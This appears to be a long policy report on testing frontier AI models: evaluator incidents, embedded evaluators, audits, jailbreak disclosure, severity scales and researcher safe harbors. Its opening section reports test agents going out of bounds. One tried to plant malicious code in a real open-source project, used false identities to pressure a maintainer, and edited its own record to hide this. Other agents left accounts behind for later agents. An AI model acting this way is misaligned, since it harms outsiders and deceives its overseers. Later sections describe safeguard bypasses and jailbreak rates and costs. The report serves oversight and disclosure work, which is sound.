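AISI had one of these incidents while comparing two simulated networks. It ran seven models on the networks, for a total of 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. The agents had access to the open internet because they needed it to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs used that access to take unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

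AISI recorded 19 out-of-bounds actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. This implies that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with 1 of the 35 Sol runs. These numbers are a poor guide to each model's general tendencies because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

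In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

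AISI noticed the behavior only when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The behavior had begun three days earlier. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

Anthropic and OpenAI had let AISI test their models this way, but GitHub, which hosted the project, had not agreed. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The project's maintainer hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment on deception either. In the consumer group's scam study, by contrast, every recipient would have consented in advance.

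The test was partly to blame. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering or stay away from real targets. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents in other runs had everything they needed and still went out of bounds, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what happened. In conventional security testing, people agree on rules of engagement and generally understand what a reasonable client would forbid. AISI had assumed that a model with safety training would understand this too.

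Similar incidents happened elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during its own cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security reports that the cause was a misconfiguration that left another company's testing environment connected to the internet. AISI's report on Astra cites an August 2026 Reuters story that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. CyberScoop reported that a private cybersecurity tester had also found models exploiting parts of the open internet.

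These cases suggest that approved testing isn't always safer than unapproved testing. Researchers who only type questions about diets into ChatGPT can't accidentally break into someone else's server. The approved tests carried that risk because testers gave capable agents internet access and, in AISI's case, removed the filters that might have stopped them. Unaffiliated researchers who test agents could cause similar trouble, but the vendor's filters would normally still be on.

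The vendor's permission also wouldn't settle a legal complaint from someone whose computer an agent broke into. The tester could argue that she didn't intend the intrusion, but that argument would be weaker for a second intrusion.

AISI is tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also require testers to justify giving an agent internet access. The evaluators' own security matters too, because they hold access that attackers might want. METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its API keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

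### The promises of September 2026

These incidents strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators access earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may also do harm while only the company's employees are using it. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can test those procedures by sending prompts.

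In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. A few weeks later, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that included independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

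Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private than in public, according to Reuters. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

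Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. This description of the access is Anthropic's own, and METR's reports will be better evidence of what METR can actually see and do. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

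Accenture is a less convincing choice than METR. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good work, but a favorable report from it would be weaker evidence than the same report from a group with no such ties.

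On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains how their tasks differ. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

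Transluce has published its terms in more detail than most evaluators do. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI staff, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment.

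OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although these may be the models that most need outside scrutiny. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

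Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

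Apollo's evaluators face much tighter rules for talking to OpenAI staff than an employee would. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest others. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

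Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, she says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

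There was already some reason to worry that staff would not speak freely. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's commitment. That seems right, since Transluce rejects the comparison with employee-level access and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The pilots are still a real advance on testing a finished model a few days before launch. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which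 could come closer to Altman's commitment.

### From invitations to audits

These arrangements all depend on the vendor's willingness. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments use only public products and information, and companies that grant more access usually write a separate contract for each evaluator. The company can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper proposes replacing these contracts with standardized audits of the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

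They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on the company's information and can mainly describe a particular system. They regard this as the best that current practice achieves and recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI developers. The second level requires more private information and less trust in the company's statements. It is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

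By that standard, even a well-designed pilot is limited. Apollo's team will examine certain claims about certain models, while OpenAI chooses whom the team can interview. The team could find a serious problem within that scope, but it couldn't rule out that OpenAI had hidden one elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They propose a separate body to supervise auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, and suggest urgently looking for ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain business from such a system. But the proposals would also restrict those organizations, so the paper does more than promote their services.

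An audit's conclusion may become misleading within days if the company changes its model or filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. A red team using an ordinary account could help detect such changes because it tests the current version of the product.

### What each kind of study can offer

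Approved and unapproved studies are hard to reproduce for different reasons. An approved evaluator may get a fixed version of a model and so be able to repeat a test exactly. But other researchers can't run Astra without its classifiers, so they have to trust AISI's results or persuade OpenAI to give them the same access. Anyone with an account can try to repeat the campaign groups' tests of ChatGPT, but OpenAI may have changed the product since.

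A finding is stronger when it appears in both vendor-approved and independent studies. If AISI found that a model tended to deceive people when its filters were off, an unaffiliated group could look for milder deception in the public app. If the group found some, the vendor could no longer argue that the model deceived people only under artificial conditions.

The table compares typical studies, and a particular agreement may be better or worse.

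| | Vendor-approved study | Study without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can include unreleased models, disabled safeguards, raw reasoning and internal records | The product customers use, with its safeguards on |
| Severity | Can test severe harms with specialist help, but an agent without filters may hurt outsiders | Usually limited by ethics, law, expertise or fear of a ban |
| Independence | The vendor may choose the tester, limit the question or pay for the work, and can decline to invite the tester back | The tester chooses the question, but may avoid some topics for fear of the vendor or favor results that suit a campaign |
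| Reproducibility | Fixed versions make exact repeats possible, but only for people with the same access | Anyone with an account can try if the prompts are public, but the product may have changed |
| Publication | The vendor can often delay or redact a report and sometimes has to approve it | The tester decides what to publish and when, and bears the legal risk |

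## Who receives a finding, and who decides how serious it is?

A tester who works without permission can publish whatever she finds, but the flaw will be fixed only if someone who can change the product learns about it, preferably before people who would exploit it do. Software security has a routine for this, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, stays quiet for a limited time, usually a few months, while the vendor works on a fix, and then publishes.

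If a flaw affects several companies, a neutral coordinator can manage the disclosure process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University as a model in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Since 1988, the center has taken reports, arranged fixes among the affected vendors and then published advisories, so no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

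### Why AI flaws fit this routine badly

A jailbreak may work on models from many vendors, whereas a software bug is usually in one company's code. Longpre and colleagues, who built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI to deal with this problem, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The finder therefore has to contact each vendor herself. But some bug bounties require a non-disclosure agreement, which, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, doesn't clearly let participants tell a second vendor about a jailbreak that affects both.

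AI flaws also rarely have a clean fix. A software company can often correct the faulty code, but when an AI vendor retrains its model or tightens a filter, some attacks may still get through, and a tighter filter blocks more innocent requests. Google has argued that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and don't suit a disclosure program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if they are right, outsiders will often struggle to tell when a vendor has fixed a jailbreak, so an embargo that lifts only after a fix might never end. A calendar deadline therefore matters more here than for ordinary software.

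Many reporting programs don't accept jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude them from whatever disclosure programs they have, which cover conventional security problems such as access to other users' accounts. Google's customers can click a thumbs-down button or report illegal content, but neither option lets them describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

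OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only through bounties that admit selected participants and bind them to secrecy. The vendor grades each submission against criteria that participants can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that vendors have a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is, since a serious one embarrasses them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so the two have a stake in this debate, but they quote the secrecy rules from the programs' own terms.

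Anthropic's terms require participants to get consent before disclosing findings, even resolved ones. Such secrecy is easy to justify while a weapons jailbreak still works, but harder afterward. The company could reply that a technique it has blocked may still work on a competitor's model. That would be a good reason to tell the competitor, but the agreement doesn't clearly allow this.

### The FLARE-AI survey

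Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and groups that collect incident reports. Three let the reporter stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Anonymity matters to unaffiliated testers because reporting a flaw to a vendor often means admitting that they broke its terms.

These counts cover how the systems are designed, not what happened to the reports people sent. They can also mislead readers interested mainly in jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic's HackerOne form is among the nine that allow disclosure, but Longpre and colleagues list its scope as security vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks covered by Anthropic's weapons bounty fall under that program's stricter rules.

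The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields. The longest had 53 and was for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. Most forms had a field for the model's name but no separate field for its version or for how the user had accessed it. Only two included a question about whether the reporter had published the finding or was about to, although recipients said this information was critical for deciding what to handle first.

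There was almost no guidance on illegal material, even though sending it as evidence can be a crime. Only the AI Incident Database told people filing reports what to do about child sexual abuse material, though Google directs them to a separate channel for illegal content.

The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Most of the experts worked in North America or Europe, so the survey may miss problems that testers face elsewhere.

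### What FLARE-AI does

FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups by showing only the questions that apply. Suppose the consumer group from the earlier examples used it to report its diet study. The group would first answer whether the flaw had already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involved child sexual abuse material. It would answer no to all three and skip the questions about malicious actors. If it had answered yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the form would have directed it to the proper authorities and stopped the submission.

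The group would have to complete only six fields, though it could fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI would then produce a report in a format that other organizations' software can read. The group could download the report and send it itself, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients the group chose from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. If the report named a particular model, the tool would suggest relevant recipients. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves, but any recipient's copy could leak.

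Longpre and colleagues haven't yet shown that the tool gets more flaws reported or fixed, and they leave its effect on reporting rates and on the speed of handling reports to future research. Their evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. The sessions were a reasonable test of whether invited experts can complete the form. The team corrected the problems participants raised, including ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options.

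OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design. Several of the organizations consulted have promised to connect their systems to the tool, but a vendor can still ignore a report it receives.

### Prompts, outputs or only rates

The finder also has to decide how much to tell the public. Publishing the prompts lets other people repeat the test and judge whether the questions were fair. Plain questions about diets give attackers nothing they couldn't have written themselves, but if the prompts contain a jailbreak, publishing them gives attackers a method they can use.

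When researchers publish a model's outputs, readers can decide whether an answer was harmful. This is useful when the definition of harm is debatable, as it was when ParentsTogether Action counted excessive praise from a chatbot as a harm. But some outputs, such as a working recipe for a toxin, are too dangerous to publish.

A study can also publish only its rates. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models with combinations of publicly documented techniques. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

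The public can learn a lot from those figures about which vendors have invested in safeguards, but readers can't use them to check whether the graders mistook vague answers for dangerous ones. Publishing such figures can also help attackers. According to the announcement, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so an attacker could see which model to try first.

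Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. Researchers could tell governments and other affected vendors sooner. Keeping prompts confidential is sensible for weapons jailbreaks. It would be too strict for the diet study, because withholding forty ordinary questions would protect nobody and would stop other groups from checking the result. If the prompts are dangerous, an independent expert could inspect them and publicly confirm the rate.

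### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about one finding took Anthropic's most capable public model off the market. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. By June 11, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

Amazon was affiliated with Anthropic. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023, and it offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It was also an early member of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive security work. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe Amazon's work as stress-testing and don't say whether Anthropic had authorized it.

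Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the bypass promptly, which is how coordinated disclosure should begin. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject, according to two people familiar with Amazon. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

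The sequence sounds less accidental in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. According to that article, Amazon called officials on the evening of June 11 to share its report, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat".

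Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It required the company to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline worldwide by about 10 p.m.

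Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those used through an API.

Amazon's position affected who received its finding. Jassy could take it to a cabinet secretary within a day, while Barton-Cooper, who had evidence about a chemical weapon, couldn't get a person at xAI to answer his email.

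### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Administration officials thought this unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that they thought Mythos had set a new bar and didn't see less capable models as national security threats. On that view, even a partial bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was alarming because of the model behind them. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but easy to resolve.

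Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only routine defensive work. To support this, the company gave the same problems to weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had obtained help that defenders routinely need and that all AI models should be able to provide.

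More than 40 people, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who led the effort, distinguished between demonstrating that a vulnerability is real and carrying out an attack. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon hadn't claimed Fable could search an entire operating system for flaws.

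These specialists had some stake in the matter because they want strong models for their own defensive work, and Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report. But they had no obvious reason to play down a real threat to the systems they protect, and their account matches Anthropic's retest.

The retest covers only what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. It can't rule out that the same bypass would have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 might have found vulnerabilities that weaker models miss. Testers could check this by applying the bypass to problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. The officials Axios and Fortune quoted offered no technical evidence that the bypass would have worked on such problems, so the public evidence favors Anthropic's view of the finding but isn't conclusive.

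### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within two days of the directive, but the talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

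By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't cover other techniques testers might find. Anthropic also says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, they disagreed with another part of the government, which had found the safeguards inadequate.

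The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained the model was too restrictive before the change. Anthropic made its product less useful to close a bypass that, in its view, had exposed nothing dangerous.

Anthropic also promised to notify government officials when it learns of significant jailbreaks and to let them test new safeguards. If someone reports a serious jailbreak to the company, the government may now hear about it too.

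### A scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, neither side could cite an agreed definition of a serious jailbreak. Anthropic then began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that found the bypass helped write it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which scores jailbreaks on four axes.

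| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
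| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0. Assessors can raise the provisional level, for instance if the jailbreak has no near-term fix, but they can't lower it. The draft leaves open who makes that judgment.

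On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would be at level 0 because weaker public models could do the same work. If the bypass could have reached abilities unique to Mythos, the capability gain would be above zero, the other axes would count, and the finding might score quite high. Its breadth would probably be above zero too, because it involved more than one vulnerability. Anthropic had told officials that the bypass was relatively simple, which helped its argument that the finding was minor. But a simple technique scores as more serious than a difficult one on the axes for weaponization and discoverability.

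The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain. Anthropic obviously benefits from a scale that would classify the finding as informational. The principle is still reasonable, because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

That principle also means a jailbreak's score can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been serious, but one that let a model find it today would be at level 0, because every scanner detects it. A report should therefore give the date of the assessment and name the tools used for comparison.

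The baseline also depends on other vendors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that attackers can turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If one company's model readily gives dangerous help, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model adds less risk and receives a lower severity score. This is a fair measure of added risk, but it means that one vendor's carelessness can lower the scores of jailbreaks found in other vendors' models.

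### Which axes can an outsider score?

An outsider can sometimes score capability gain. She can show that the gain is zero by finding one widely available tool that does the same job, as Anthropic did with weaker models. Showing a large gain is harder, because she would have to establish that no such tool exists and would need an expert to judge whether the output helps. She also can't run the model without its safeguards to see how much of its full ability the jailbreak has unlocked.

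Breadth is easier to measure. A tester can try the same technique on different kinds of task and count the successes, as FAR.AI did across several fields. But each additional task requires her to ask for more harmful material and gives the vendor another reason to close her account. If she stops at her severity cap, her breadth score is only a minimum.

To assess ease of weaponization, a researcher can record how many attempts the technique takes and ask a less experienced colleague to repeat it. This measures the effort needed to get the output. She can't responsibly attack a real target, so she would have to estimate the effort needed to use the output in an attack.

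Outsiders can also estimate discoverability from the cost of a search. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 looking for a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding one. This doesn't conflict with Amazon's result, because Amazon's bypass could be real and still work on far fewer than three-quarters of harmful requests. Outsiders can't find out how many other people already have a technique, though the vendor may see signs of that in its logs.

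Some scales rely more on what outsiders can measure. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's AI bug bounty program, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10. The score combines the share of tested vendors affected (25%), the share of tested models affected (15%), how well the technique transfers between subjects (30%), and how dangerous the outputs are (30%). If a tester tries five vendors, a jailbreak that works on all of them gets 2.5 points for vendors, and one that works on only one gets 0.5.

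Anthropic scores a jailbreak's breadth by the number of tasks and targets it covers, not the number of vendors it affects. A jailbreak that unlocked one narrow task in every company's product would score low on breadth, although its disclosure would be among the hardest to coordinate because so many vendors would have to respond.

Neither approach would suit every study. Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, and its most important axis, which concerns new capability, would be a poor guide to the findings of the campaign groups that posed as children. A suicide note written for a depressed thirteen-year-old could do harm even though it gives her no new capability.

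### The position in late 2026

Anthropic launched a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it much more open than the weapons bounties. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected vendors, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The program doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of government pressure, since the company's channel for weapons jailbreaks remains closed even though the risks there are at least comparable.

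The program's scope is narrow. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud unless it involves malware or another cyber element, so the consumer group's study of scam messages would probably fall outside it. The diet study probably would too.

The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The framework uses the same severity scale, or at least a very similar one, and rates capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope only if it works, without being redesigned, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that the company had helped write the framework.

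The Forum stresses that a zero means vendors should handle the jailbreak through their ordinary policies, not that it is harmless. Version 1.0 is still a proposal. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

A common scale would help vendors and governments compare findings, but vendors could still do the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do this instead. It would receive jailbreak reports all year, grade them with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected vendor and the relevant government agencies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and would release statistics on how quickly each vendor responded. Until the clearinghouse exists, they suggest that vendors let finders appeal a grade to an independent expert, and that company leaders sign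 off on any decision to overrule that expert.

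## Would a safe harbor for researchers remove the limits?

A safe harbor, meaning a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers, could stop a vendor from suing a researcher over a finding or closing her account. An independent clearinghouse could grade the finding and pass it on, but it couldn't offer that protection. Longpre and 22 co-authors published a detailed safe harbor proposal for AI in March 2024. If vendors adopted all of it, testers would have much less to fear from the terms of service. They would still be subject to criminal law, and they would see little more of the system than other customers do.

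### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue researchers over good-faith testing if they follow established rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend their accounts for that testing. Both would cover research into any flaw, including every kind of output that the company's usage policy forbids.

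In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy, avoid harming users and avoid disrupting the company's business. Eight of the paper's authors summarized these duties in a Knight First Amendment Institute post that accompanied an open letter to AI companies.

Keeping researchers' accounts open is harder for a vendor than not suing them, which requires no action, because the vendor has to tell researchers from attackers while they are still using the product. Longpre and colleagues suggest that vendors let universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers before they start. The approving institution would give its researchers traceable keys to the vendor's API and take responsibility for any misuse of the keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

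A vendor that didn't want to share control over access could instead offer an independent appeal after a suspension. The paper sketches how this might work, and the consumer group's scam study can serve as an example. Before testing, the group would register its investigators, its API key, its dates and the forbidden topics it planned to raise. Suppose the vendor's monitoring then flagged the account for writing fraudulent messages. The vendor would look up the registration and check three things:

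- whether the group belonged to a recognized research institution
- whether the flagged messages matched the registered topics and dates
- whether the group had broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing a flaw without notice

If the group passed and the vendor was still worried, the vendor could suspend the account but would have to explain why to the group's supervisor. The group could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, and should get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

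Thirty days is a long time for a study of a product that changes every week. Registration also warns the vendor that a test is coming, unless a university holds the form and reveals it only if the vendor flags the account. Registering an API key wouldn't protect a group's accounts on a consumer app.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues propose judging good faith after the test, by what the researcher did. They take this from an earlier proposal for social media research, which based protection on a person's conduct instead of her credentials. A professor and a blogger who sent the same prompts and reported the results in the same way would get the same protection. The vendor often can't judge good faith earlier, because a fraud researcher and a fraudster may look the same until one reports the flaw and the other sends a pensioner the scam message the model wrote.

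A tester can't be certain that she is protected while she is testing. Specific rules would help. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a safe harbor that depends on whether there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's rules of engagement. The vendor would then have to show that the researcher broke a rule, which is harder than questioning her motives.

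Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the vendor not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that power in their safe harbors for security research. A company with this power can withdraw protection from a study that embarrasses it. If protection depends on stated conditions instead, a researcher can at least argue in court that she met them.

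### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In January 2024, OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by widening its safe harbor to also cover "model vulnerability research". As of November 2025, OpenAI promised a safe harbor for "model issues research" in its security bounty rules, even though it paid nothing for jailbreaks and had a separate form for reporting them.

Those bounty rules take precedence over OpenAI's other agreements where they conflict, so a researcher could argue that the promise overrides the usage policies' ban on unsolicited safety testing. The argument is decent, but I would not risk an account on it, because the promise covers only research that complies with the bounty rules, and these classify problems with prompts and responses as "strictly out of scope". The rules also require researchers to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorizes release,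 which it aims to do within 90 days. It isn't clear whether this requirement applies to a jailbreak reported on the other form. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no reply.

OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March. It accepts reports of some flaws that aren't conventional security problems, such as hidden text that hijacks another user's AI agent at least half the time. It also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans, but jailbreaks are again out of scope, and the announcement contains no safe harbor.

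Anthropic's promise is narrower. In its bug bounty policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for security vulnerabilities in good faith, which it judges "in our sole determination". Jailbreaks and harmful content are out of scope, although the company asks people who find them to email enough detail to reproduce the problem. People who do so have no clear promise of protection. The safe harbor also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could still close a researcher's account without breaking its promise. Its later program invites anyone to report jailbreaks, but only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

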